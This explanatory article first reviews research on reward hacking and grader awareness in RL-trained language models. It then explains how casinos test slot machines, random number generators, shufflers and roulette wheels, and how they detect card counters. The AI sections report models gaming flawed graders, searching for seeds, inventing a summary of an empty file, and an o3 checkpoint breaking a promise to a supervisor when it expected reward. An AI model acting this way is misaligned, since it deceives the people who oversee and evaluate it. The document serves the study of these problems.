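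The formula covers only accepted answers, but rejected answers get a negative advantage, which sharpens the contrast. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The pattern that passes 61% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.96 in groups where the judge accepts 20% of answers, but about −0.06 in groups where the judge accepts 64%. Training therefore slightly discourages the exploit when the policy can usually solve the problem.

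Problem difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of two datasets. But Thaman's agents also exploited flaws more often on harder tasks, and the coding agent that searched for random seeds did so particularly where it had found no legitimate solution. Those agents weren't being trained during the tests, so GRPO can't have caused the difference directly, but earlier training on problems they seldom solved could have taught them to exploit flaws when a task is hard.

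All this evidence comes from one small policy, integer-answer maths problems and 14 already known patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned versions of the model. Planting the patterns shows what happens when the policy already produces an exploit a few per cent of the time, but not how a policy first comes to produce it. A larger model might find something outside the 14 patterns, perhaps by reasoning about what the judge accepts.

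### Measuring whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader

A model that learns about its grader can change its behaviour without first finding an exploit by chance. In one test at OpenAI, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as adjusting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which a model might do without considering the grader, for example by skipping difficult tests out of a habit it learned in training. A reward-seeking model might behave well for as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

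That second possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that wants to do the task and one that wants a high score will often act identically. Telling a model what the grader rewards isn't a reliable test, since models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented research papers, news articles and textbooks that presented some claim about the grader as true.

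Suppose the documents say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It might be seeking reward. It might also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or the documents might just have brought them to mind. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They train one copy of the model on documents that say the grader prefers list comprehensions and someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
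2. They train another copy on documents that say the reverse.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from the first copy's.

The difference is called the grader gap, and a positive gap means the model tends to agree with the grader rather than the other party. Both copies have seen text about list comprehensions and loops, so the effect of familiarity should largely cancel out.

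Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed fairly small throughout. RL seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

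The same method can be used to test honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. An evaluator who tested the late checkpoint only when it expected a reward for honesty would have judged it much more honest than the earlier one.

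To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers applied the method to models whose training they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. The trained model's average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, up from 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned reward hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to flatter.

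The method shows that what a model has learned about its grader affects what it does, but not whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't measure how well a model can work out unaided what a grader checks, because the documents supply the answer. The documents were false, but the models acted on them anyway. So a model that reasons its way to an exploit is limited by the accuracy of its beliefs about the grader. If those beliefs are wrong, it may overlook a real flaw and try to exploit one that doesn't exist, as o3 did when it searched for answers that nobody had stored.

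### Reasoning about graders during training

Models also form their own ideas about graders. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards, grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on, a habit the company calls "metagaming". It appeared in both capability and alignment tests. In one test, the share of runs with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise there. Sometimes o3 searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

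Metagaming can become harder to see later in training. In a test about falsifying logs, the share of runs with visible metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

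Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning early in that model's training, even in tasks that never mentioned a grader. When adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, the model listed what "the grader probably checks". When asked to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, it speculated that the clock in the grader's environment might show an earlier date, and did not ask about the mistake. Anthropic worries that the model at this early stage was putting the appearance of success ahead of actually succeeding, though it saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model.

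Anthropic also looked for awareness of graders that the model didn't express. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. A second model judged whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the tool found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Signs that the model was trying to game the grader appeared in 0.5% of all episodes, including some in which the prompt did mention grading.

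These are rough estimates. The tool can produce descriptions that don't match what the model is doing, and Anthropic doesn't trust it to give precise rates. The researchers also checked only 50 randomly chosen points in each episode, so they may have missed some cases.

A second *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, examines which kinds of training produce this awareness. Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their language-model graders. Awareness was much more common in the high-risk environments, and it increased during training. Signs of exploitation appeared almost only in those environments. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn to think about graders where doing so earns reward.

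Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, but its code changed little, so the flaw it had found in this case was mostly that the grader rewarded certain kinds of presentation.

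Anthropic found little grader awareness when employees used the model for real work. When it rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits of presentation became less common, although awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also contribute to those habits. Anthropic saw no sign that any of this had seriously damaged the model's alignment. It ran these analyses on a version that differed from the released model in important ways, so the results may not carry over.

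### When understanding comes before exploitation

Both routes can occur in the same training run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems, using a grader with three known flaws. They held out a complete set of tests to identify programs that passed the grader without solving the problem.

At regular intervals, the model was asked whether each program in a fixed set was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain any difference. The main model, which has 14 billion parameters, passed the study's threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader's verdict at about step 47, and for explaining how a program exploited the grader at about step 103. Sustained exploitation, meaning that at least a quarter of the model's programs exploited the grader in two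 consecutive evaluations, didn't begin until about step 164.

The scores could also help predict later exploitation. Some checkpoints exploited the grader less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions. Twenty steps later, their exploitation rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints that already exploited the grader 15% to 30% of the time but did badly on the questions averaged only 25% after the same number of steps.

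However, the model may not have understood its first exploit when it found it. At step 40, 82% of the model's reasoning about programs that exploited the grader treated them as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and 74% acknowledged that the program was wrong. The model may have first found an exploit by trial and error, mistaking it for a real solution, and started using it regularly only after reasoning out why it worked.

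The understanding also lasted after the model stopped using it. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, the exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to their questions barely changed. When they brought the flawed grader back, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps instead of 164. Exposure measured just before the flawed grader returned would have been low, because the model rarely produced exploits then, and would probably have been a poor predictor of how quickly they came back.

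The questions could exaggerate what the model had worked out, because a model that can explain an exploit when asked may not think of it while writing a program. Beigi and colleagues also suppressed the internal activity linked to the three abilities, and exploitation fell by 26 percentage points. This suggests that the abilities contribute to exploitation, although the suppression also made ordinary failures more common.

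### Does RL make models more likely to exploit flaws?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The second model in each pair is the first after further training that included RL on reasoning problems. The paper tests both models in up to eight settings where they could score well by doing something the user wouldn't want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. A model exploits the setting by inventing a summary of the empty file.

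The RL-trained model exploited its task more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase was for OLMo, whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two RL-trained models. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose in every setting but one. It roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% elsewhere. Much of the RL used coding problems, so this difference suggests that models learn exploits most readily for the kind of task they train on.

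The comparison can't show which part of the training caused the increase. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, because the earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated settings before they had a chance to cheat. OLMo's further training also included a stage that wasn't RL. Even if RL was responsible, it could have rewarded particular exploits that the models then applied to new tasks, or taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

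They also tested whether more reasoning leads to more exploitation. All six models had higher exploit rates at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models exploited their tasks at least as often with no reasoning at all. More reasoning may help a model find a flaw, but evidently a model can exploit one without it.

Two other results point to different causes. In Helff and colleagues' training experiment, the shortcut spread only under the flawed checker, so RL alone wasn't enough to spread it. But OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking during the part of o3's training when reasoning about graders increased. If OpenAI's detection was reliable, a model can learn to reason about its grader without earning many rewards for cheating. In that case, a developer who removed every exploit from the training environments might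 still end up with a model that looks for them elsewhere.

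## How do casinos test their games?

A slot machine's manufacturer starts by listing every prize and how often it should come up. Anyone with this list, called a PAR sheet, can calculate what share of the money bet the machine will keep in the long run.

Suppose a machine picks one of 8,000 equally likely outcomes on each spin and pays these prizes, measured in bets.

| Prize | Outcomes that pay it | Share of money wagered that it returns |
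|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 12 | 15.0% |
| 20 | 80 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 400 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 916 | 22.9% |
| Nothing | 6,591 | 0% |

This machine pays out 92.9% of the money wagered, so its theoretical hold, the share the casino expects to keep, is 7.1%. Casinos in downtown Las Vegas have kept a similar share, 7.17%, since 2004, according to university figures reported by ArcaMax. The standard deviation of a single spin is 9.99 bets, about ten times that of a bet on red at roulette. The top prize returns only a tenth of the money wagered but accounts for about four fifths of the variance. This makes it hard to check later whether the machine is paying what it should.

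The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) sets limits on this table. For every wager it offers, a machine must return a mathematically demonstrable share of at least 75% of the money bet. Every outcome must be possible on every play. If the machine imitates a live card game, each card must come up as often as it would in the live game, unless the machine displays a notice to players that the odds differ.

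Nevada also forbids machines from changing how they work based on their actual hold. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), has the same rule. A machine that paid out more after a profitable week would come closer to its theoretical hold, but players could look for machines that had recently kept more than expected and play those.

### What the laboratory checks

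An independent laboratory then tests the machine. One of the largest is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private company that has tested gaming devices since 1989 and writes standards that many regulators adopt or adapt. Its standard for gaming machines is GLI-11. GLI still lists version 3.0, from 2016, as current.

GLI-11 (GLI, 2016) requires the laboratory to read the source code and test the output, because each check can reveal flaws that the other misses. Suppose a generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 15 and a game needs one from 0 to 9. Dividing by 10 and keeping the remainder would make each number from 0 to 5 come up twice as often as each number from 6 to 9. GLI-11 lets the program avoid this bias by discarding numbers from 10 to 15 and drawing again.

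Testing the output would soon catch that mistake. But if the generator had about 4.3 billion possible values and the game had 8,000 outcomes, the same mistake would make some outcomes more likely than others by only two parts in a million. No practical amount of output would reveal a bias that small, though a reviewer could see the mistake in the code.

GLI names seven kinds of test for the output and lets the laboratory choose among them. The chi-squared test compares how often each value appears with how often it should. For each value, the laboratory squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. A runs test checks for streaks that are too long or too short, and a serial correlation test checks whether one number helps to predict a later one. The toy generator described earlier would pass the chi-squared test, since its numbers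 are equally common, but fail a runs test, since its odd and even numbers alternate.

GLI judges the tests together at a 99% confidence level, so a perfect generator should fail about once in a hundred submissions. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) instead require a chi-squared test at 95%. A higher confidence level accepts larger deviations as chance, so it passes more flawed generators on the same data. GLI therefore requires enough data to detect significant deviations reliably.

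Some random number generators draw on physical noise, such as heat in a circuit, and can deteriorate with age. In Nevada, a machine that uses one must run a chi-squared test on its latest 10,000 outcomes and lock itself after two failures in a row. At the 95% level, a perfect generator fails one test in 20. If each test uses a fresh batch of outcomes, two consecutive failures happen about once in 420 tests, or once in 4.2 million outcomes. Requiring a second failure makes false alarms rare, but a faulty generator can keep affecting games until it fails two tests in a row.

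A certificate applies only to what the laboratory tested. An older version of GLI's submission rules, GLI (2018), requires a new certificate for a generator if its code changes, it moves to a different microprocessor, or it has to produce numbers outside the tested range.

### What the standards require of seeds

The rules on predictability have become stricter, first for online games and now for machines in casinos. GLI-11 makes cryptographic strength optional. GLI-19 (GLI, 2020) makes it compulsory for online games and defines it as resistance to an intelligent attacker who has modern computers and may know the generator's source code. Nevada will require a cryptographically secure generator in software-based machines approved from 1 January 2027. *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (Dreitzer, 2026) put the new standard into effect on 13 March 2026.

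Ontario has separate rules for casino machines and for its charitable gaming centres. An undated AGCO standard sets the rules for the centres. The table compares the requirements for software generators.

| Standard | Statistical tests | Seeds | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-11, gaming machines | Judged together at 99% | Set by an unpredictable event; machines must not synchronise | Generator's state must change between games, unless it is cryptographic |
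| GLI-19, online games | Judged together at 99% | Not from the time alone; no two games may share a seed | Cryptographic strength required |
| Nevada Gaming Control Board, approved before 2027 | Chi-squared at 95% | No fixed seed | Generator must run constantly, at 100 or more numbers a second |
| Nevada Gaming Control Board, approved from 2027 | Chi-squared at 95%, plus a recognised set of tests | Covered by the cryptographic requirement | Cryptographic security required |
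| AGCO, casino machines | Independence, uniformity and unpredictability | Covered by the cryptographic requirement | Cryptographic strength required |
| AGCO, charitable gaming | 99%, including frequency, runs and serial correlation | Nobody may be able to determine them | No detectable patterns |

Nevada's older rule relies on the same method the Atari programmers used when they generated a random number on every frame of the title screen. It works only because few people can time a button press to a hundredth of a second. Nevada also forbids these older machines from generating numbers in advance for future play. If a game has to fix some outcomes ahead of time, as with a shuffled deck, the machine must keep them inaccessible.

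### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Statistical tests look for particular kinds of pattern, so numbers can pass them and still be predictable to someone who knows the program that produced them. For example, the digits of pi pass the usual tests for randomness, as far as anyone has found, but anyone who recognises them can look up the next one. The Mersenne Twister, a random number generator, also does well on most tests, though its output is predictable. In 2014 a ring of players profited by predicting slot machines that regulators had approved.

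Under Nevada's new definition, a secure generator must pass tests, resist compromise by someone who learns its past or current internal state, and satisfy the "next-bit test". A generator satisfies the next-bit test if no feasible method can predict its next bit from all the earlier ones noticeably better than guessing. No laboratory can run this test, because it would have to try every feasible method. Confidence that a generator satisfies it comes from using a published design that cryptographers have tried and failed to break.

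Someone who can guess a generator's seed can predict its output, even if the design is secure, and testing the output won't reveal that the seed is guessable. GLI-19 therefore addresses the seed separately from the output. It also requires the generator to mix in fresh outside randomness periodically, which limits how long a successful attack can last.

### Keno in Montreal and poker online

In keno, players try to match 20 numbers drawn from 80. In April 1994, Daniel Corriveau reportedly picked 19 of the 20 winning numbers three times in a row at the Casino de Montréal. For a player who marks 20 numbers, the chance of matching exactly 19 in one fair draw is about one in three quadrillion. Corriveau said he had used a computer to find a pattern. According to the usual account, the casino's electronic generator restarted from the same seed every morning, so it produced the same draws in the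 same order each day. Accounts usually put his winnings at around 600,000 Canadian dollars, though the figure varies, and they disagree on why the generator restarted this way. Investigators cleared him, and the casino paid.

One day's draws could have passed every test in GLI-11's list, so a tester would have had to restart the machine to find that it repeated its numbers. US federal rules for bingo-style machines in tribal casinos, reproduced by FindLaw, now forbid a generator from repeating an earlier stream of numbers when it starts. They also forbid any two generators from producing the same stream.

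ASF Software, which supplied programs for online poker, published its shuffling code to show that its games were fair. In 1999 a team at Reliable Software Technologies, a software security company, read the code and found several mistakes.

One was a simple mistake. The program went through the deck and swapped each card with one in a random position, but it chose only from the first 51 positions, so the card that started last could never finish last.

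Even with the slip corrected, the shuffle would have been biased, because the program could swap each card with one in any position, including positions it had already processed. With three cards, each of the three swaps has three possible positions, so there are 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders of the cards. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, some orders must be more likely than others.

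The seed was the most serious problem. A deck has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but the generator's 32-bit seed allowed at most 4.3 billion of them. The program set the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which reduced the possibilities to 86.4 million. The team cut this to about 200,000 by synchronising a clock with the server's, and an ordinary computer could search that many during a hand.

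A player could then identify the whole deck from five known cards, two in the player's hand and three on the table. Five cards can appear in about 312 million sequences, so a wrong candidate would almost never match by chance. The coding agent used much the same method when it tried seeds until a copy of its Minigrid puzzle matched the real one.

Publishing the code revealed the flaws to outsiders, but ASF had not found them before release. This doesn't mean ASF should have kept the code secret, since a cryptographic generator with an unguessable seed stays unpredictable even to people who have read its code. GLI-19's definition of cryptographic strength allows for an attacker who has read the code.

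Some online casinos now let players check each result through a method called "provably fair". GLI's draft of GLI-19 version 4.0, which GLI (2026) released for public comment in July, adds rules for it. The method typically works like this:

1. The casino picks a secret server seed and publishes a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the seed.
2. The player contributes a second seed.
3. The game calculates each result from both seeds and a counter that changes with every bet.
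4. The casino later reveals its seed, and the player checks the fingerprint and recalculates the results.

This stops the casino from switching seeds after it has seen the bets. It doesn't protect the casino if the server seed is easy to guess, because the published fingerprint lets a player confirm a guess. The draft also expands GLI's general requirements for generator strength.

### Shufflers and wheels

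A laboratory can't review the source code of a physical device, so it relies more on watching what the device does. For wheels, shufflers and similar devices, GLI requires at least 10,000 recorded outcomes, though a regulator can accept fewer or ask for more. The laboratory must set up and service the device as a casino would. The certificate also depends on the parts that produce the randomness, so a shuffler that passed with plastic cards needs separate approval for paper ones.

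The manufacturer of one card shuffler asked mathematicians to evaluate it before its release, and they found a flaw. In *Analysis of Casino Shelf Shuffling Machines*, Diaconis, Fulman and Holmes (2011) examined the machine, which had ten shelves inside an opaque box. It took cards from the deck one at a time, sent each to a random shelf, and placed it at random on the top or bottom of the pile already there. It then stacked the ten piles to make the shuffled deck.

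Each card's shelf was random, but the piles kept some of the original order. Suppose the 3rd, 9th, 14th, 22nd and 30th cards of the old deck land on the same shelf. The 3rd arrives first. If the 9th and 30th go on top and the 14th and 22nd go underneath, the pile reads 30, 9, 3, 14, 22 from top to bottom. Whichever cards the machine puts on top, the numbers form a valley, falling to the earliest card and then rising. The whole deck therefore consists of at most ten valleys.

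Diaconis and colleagues measured how useful this was with a guessing game. A player who knows the old order guesses each card before seeing it. With a perfectly shuffled deck, the best strategy is to name any card that hasn't yet appeared, which gives an average of

1/52 + 1/51 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 4.5

correct guesses. With the shelf shuffler, a player who followed the rising and falling runs averaged about 9.5. A test that recorded only where each card ended up would probably have found much less wrong, because the pattern lay in the relations between neighbouring cards.

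Diaconis and colleagues also showed that running the deck through the ten shelves twice is equivalent to one pass through 200 shelves, which leaves far less of the old order. The manufacturer took their advice. Casinos already relied heavily on shuffling machines, and one company told the researchers it had about 8,000 in use.

Roulette wheels can be biased too, for example if they are tilted or a divider between pockets is loose. The obvious check is a chi-squared test on the number of times the ball lands in each pocket, but 10,000 spins aren't enough to detect many of the biases a player could exploit.

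On a fair double-zero wheel, each pocket should come up about 263 times in 10,000 spins, with a standard deviation of 16. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so it breaks even if the number comes up once in 36 spins, or about 278 times in 10,000. This break-even count is less than one standard deviation above the fair average.

Suppose one pocket comes up once in 33 spins and the other 37 remain equally likely. A player who bets on it has an edge of about 9%. In 10,000 spins, the biased pocket should come up about 303 times, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the fair average, but the most frequent pocket on a fair wheel is typically about two standard deviations above that average by chance. A chi-squared test across all 38 pockets would detect this bias about 18% of the time at the 95% level and about 6% of the time at the 99% level.

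The casino can do better by picking out the suspicious pocket from one set of results and counting only that pocket in 10,000 new spins. This detects the bias nearly four times in five at the 95% level. The spins must be new because some pocket will always look lucky in the results used to choose it. The ordinary chi-squared test also ignores where the pockets lie on the wheel. A tilt may favour several neighbouring pockets slightly, so adding their counts can reveal a bias too weak to see in any one of them.

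At 60 spins an hour, 10,000 spins take about a week of continuous play. A casino can collect much more data if its wheels have electronic displays that record each result, but wear or moving a wheel can change its bias during the collection period.

### Approval and field tests

In Nevada, a new machine needs more than a laboratory certificate before it can go on the casino floor. The Nevada Gaming Control Board may require up to two working models, take them apart, and destroy electronic parts if necessary. Its own laboratory then writes an explanation of how the machine works, without recommending for or against approval. The manufacturer has to correct any errors in the explanation and certify it under penalty of perjury.

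The board's chair can also allow or require a field test in a casino for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90 days. The manufacturer can't modify the machine during the test without permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. A field test is good for finding breakdowns and confusing displays, but it is a weak check on payouts. If people played the 8,000-outcome machine 2,000 times a day for 180 days, the measured hold would still have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

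The manufacturer or casino operator pays the independent laboratory a fee that the two negotiate directly, so a laboratory known for failing machines might lose business to a more lenient one. Nevada tries to limit this risk by barring laboratories from having any financial interest in manufacturers or casinos and from helping to design the products. Laboratories can still give advice that doesn't suggest how to design a product. The board must also approve their test methods before they use them.

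Once the machine is in use, it must check its software every time someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door. It calculates a fingerprint of the program and won't run the program unless the fingerprint matches that of the approved version. This guards against tampering, but it can't detect a flaw in the approved program.

### Actual and theoretical hold

Casinos also compare a slot machine's actual hold, the share of wagers it keeps, with its theoretical hold. They calculate the actual hold from the machine's meters, which record the total wagered and the total paid out. In Nevada's private gaming salons, the slot system must be able to produce this comparison for each machine at least monthly, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Associated Equipment Review Checklist*. It must also show results for the year and, if practicable, for at least the previous two years.

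A machine's theoretical hold can change when players switch between its games. Suppose a machine offers one game with a 5% hold and another with 10%. If players bet equal amounts on each, the machine should keep 7.5%. If they bet four fifths of their money on the first game, it should keep only 6%, and a casino that still expected 7.5% might suspect that money was going missing. Nevada therefore requires machines to keep separate totals for each payout table.

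Chance is a bigger problem. The standard error of the measured hold is the standard deviation of one spin divided by the square root of the number of spins. For the machine at the start of this section, 100,000 spins give

10 / √100,000 ≈ 0.032 bets per spin,

or 3.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a machine working exactly as designed would show a hold between roughly 1% and 13%. Each top prize alone lowers the measured hold by 0.8 points.

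Suppose a player finds a flaw that gives a 20% edge and makes 5,000 of those 100,000 spins at $1 each. The player wins $1,000 on average, and the machine's expected hold falls from 7.1% to 5.7%. That drop is less than half a standard error, so the casino would have no reason to suspect a flaw from the hold alone.

More spins make a leak easier to detect, but only slowly. The casino would need four million spins for a drop of one percentage point in the hold to equal two standard errors. It could reach that total by combining 100,000 spins from each of 40 identical machines, but the combined hold would fall by the full point only if the leak affected all of them. If it affected just one, the combined hold would fall by a fortieth of a point.

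Some rules use a fixed limit instead of calculating the expected variation. For keno in tribal casinos, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required a manager from outside the keno department to review the results at least monthly. The casino had to investigate if the month's win percentage differed by more than 3% from the previous year's. A fixed limit is simple, but how much it reveals depends on the number of games played. On the 8,000-outcome slot machine, a difference of three points is about one standard error after 110,000 spins and three standard errors after a million.

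The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires machines that involve skill to compare their actual payback with the theoretical figure every 10,000 games, and to lock themselves if the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row. This could work well for a game with small, frequent prizes. But if each comparison covered only the latest 10,000 games, a machine with the payouts of the 8,000-outcome example would be off by more than four points in about 69% of checks, and in all of any given three consecutive checks about a third of the time. A wider limit would avoid most of these false alarms but would also let larger leaks go undetected.

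## How do casinos detect advantage players?

The obvious people to suspect are those who win, but over any ordinary stretch of play a winner is far more likely to be lucky than skilled. The same noise that hides a leak in a slot machine's hold also hides a skilled player's edge. Suppose each bet has a standard deviation of σ and the player has an average edge of *e*, both measured in bets. After *n* bets the expected win is *ne* and the standard deviation of the total is σ√*n*. The expected win reaches *z* standard deviations when

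*n* = (*z*σ/*e*)².

For blackjack, 888casino, an online gambling company, puts the standard deviation at 1.14 to 1.16 bets per hand for most versions of the game and settles on 1.15. A 1% edge is in the middle of the range that Hannum and Cabot give for a skilled card counter. With a *z* of 2, the casino would need

(2 × 1.15 / 0.01)² = 230² = 52,900 hands.

A card counter with a 1% edge would need 52,900 hands to stand out, which takes 529 hours at 100 hands an hour, or about two years at five hours a week. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so a counter with a 0.5% edge would need 211,600 hands and one with a 1.5% edge about 23,500.

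Even these numbers are too low for a real counter, because they assume that the player always bets the same amount. If a player bets one unit on four hands out of five and ten units on the fifth, the large bets cause most of the swings in the results, and a 1% edge on the money wagered takes about 140,000 hands to show up equally clearly. But the casino could compare the player with an average customer, who loses about 1%, instead of with someone who breaks even. That doubles the gap and cuts the number of hands needed to a quarter.

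A harder problem is that there are so many ordinary players, and some of them win by luck. 888casino calculates that 46.5% of average players are ahead after 100 hands and 19.2% are ahead after 10,000. On the same assumptions, a counter with a 1% edge would be ahead after 10,000 hands about 81% of the time. If 999 average players and one counter each played that long, a casino that suspected every winner would suspect about 192 average players and would still miss the counter about one time in five.

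Win size alone is an unreliable way to detect card counters. Hannum and Cabot suggest that casinos investigate results outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. The upper end of that range is a win of $17,000 for a blackjack player who bets $100 a hand for 10,000 hands and plays as well as possible without counting. About 25 in 1,000 such players would exceed it by luck. A counter with a 1% edge who also bet $100 on every hand would exceed it only about a quarter of the time.

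Professional card counters are very rare. *The Costly Myths About Blackjack Card Counting* (Zender and Uyal, 2025) reports an estimate of 150 to 200 in North America, which came from two former counters. Bill Zender, a former professional counter and Nevada gaming agent who now advises casinos, put the number below 100 in 2013. Neither figure comes from a survey, but even if both are far too low, lucky customers would still far outnumber skilled ones.

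### Bets that follow the cards

Casinos can identify a card counter much sooner from the bets, which the player chooses, than from the winnings, which depend on the cards.

Each card that leaves the deck changes the odds for the next hand. In a single-deck game, according to Hannum and Cabot, removing one 5 raises the player's expected return by 0.69 percentage points, while removing one ace lowers it by 0.61. Counters keep a running total instead of memorising the cards. In the common Hi-Lo system, they add one for each card from 2 to 6, subtract one for each ten, face card or ace, and ignore the rest. They then divide the total by the number of decks still to come to get the "true count", and bet more when it is high. A running total of +6 gives a true count of 1 with six decks left and 3 with two.

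Counters also play some hands differently when the count changes, but Zender and Uyal attribute about 80% of a professional's advantage to bet size. Watching the bets is therefore more useful than watching how the hands are played.

Surveillance staff can count the same cards on video and write each bet beside the count. Zender (2013), in *Confirming a Suspected Player is Counting Cards*, calls this charting. Many ordinary customers vary their bets, perhaps raising them after a win, but they have no reason to keep matching their bets to the count. Zender advises watching at least four decks or shoes (boxes from which a dealer deals several decks) before deciding, preferably including some in which the count stays mostly low and some in which it stays mostly high.

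Programs such as Protec 21 make a similar comparison using hands that an operator enters by keyboard or voice, and they also check the player's decisions. Zender considers charting just as accurate and much cheaper, but he gives no error rates for either method.

One small published test does give some. Zutis and Hoey, in *Who's Counting?*, describe a system they built at the University of Dundee, with an overhead camera that reads the cards and judges the size of a bet from the height of the stack of chips. For *T* rounds, the system calculates the correlation between the bets *b* and the counts *c*:

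*r* = Σ(*b* − average bet)(*c* − average count) / ((*T* − 1) × standard deviation of bets × standard deviation of counts).

A value of 1 means the bets rise and fall exactly in line with the count, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relation to it. Zutis and Hoey played 30 games of 20 rounds themselves, counting cards in half of them.

| Games | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Games above 0.5 |
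|---|---|---|---|
| Without counting | −0.62 | 0.44 | 0 of 15 |
| With counting | 0.27 | 0.96 | 13 of 15 |

In the two games that a threshold of 0.5 would have missed, the count stayed negative, so the counter never had a reason to raise the bet. A stricter threshold of 0.75, which appears in the system's screenshots, would have caught only nine of the 15 games.

The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence that the system rarely flags innocent players. A detector that wrongly flagged 18% of innocent games would still make no errors in 15 of them about one time in 20. The researchers also knew what the system was looking for when they played, and they worked out a suitable threshold from the same games.

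In a short game, chance alone can produce a fairly high correlation between a player's bets and the count. If the two were unrelated and every round were independent, about 2% of 20-round games would have a correlation above 0.45. With 80 rounds, fewer than one game in 10,000 would. Accidental matches are more common in real games, where rounds aren't independent because the count and many people's bets drift slowly. The game with a correlation of −0.62 may be an example, since 20 independent rounds would produce a value that far from zero only about once in 280 games. Zender's advice to watch several shoes makes sense because an accidental match is less likely to last over more rounds.

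Reading the table was the easier part. Zutis and Hoey's system identified a card's value correctly 399 times out of 400, and measured the height of a chip stack correctly 97 times out of 100 when the stack was directly under the camera. It was less dependable in use, so they let the dealer correct the bet by hand. An earlier commercial system, MindPlay, used 14 cameras, cards marked with invisible ink, and radio tags, and cost $20,000 a table. Its maker went out of business in 2005, which Zutis and Hoey attribute to the cost, unreliable parts and slow operation.

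### Play that needs hidden information

Some decisions make sense only if the player knows something that should be secret. A blackjack player with 19 who takes another card will usually go over 21 and lose, so taking one is right only for someone who knows that the face-down card gives the dealer 20.

Most cases are less obvious, but staff can look for a pattern because the video shows the hidden card once the dealer turns it over. Suppose the dealer shows a ten and has already checked that the hidden card isn't an ace. A player with 16 normally does best to take another card. Standing is better if the hidden card is between 2 and 6, because the dealer then has to draw and may go over 21. If the hidden card is 7 or higher, standing on 16 always loses. About five hidden cards in 12 are low, so if a player stood on 16 ten times, the chance of the hidden card being low every time by luck would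 be roughly 1 in 6,300.

That figure applies to a player the staff already suspected. If they searched thousands of players for such a run, they would probably find one by chance. They would then need to test the pattern on new hands, as they would with a suspicious pocket on a roulette wheel.

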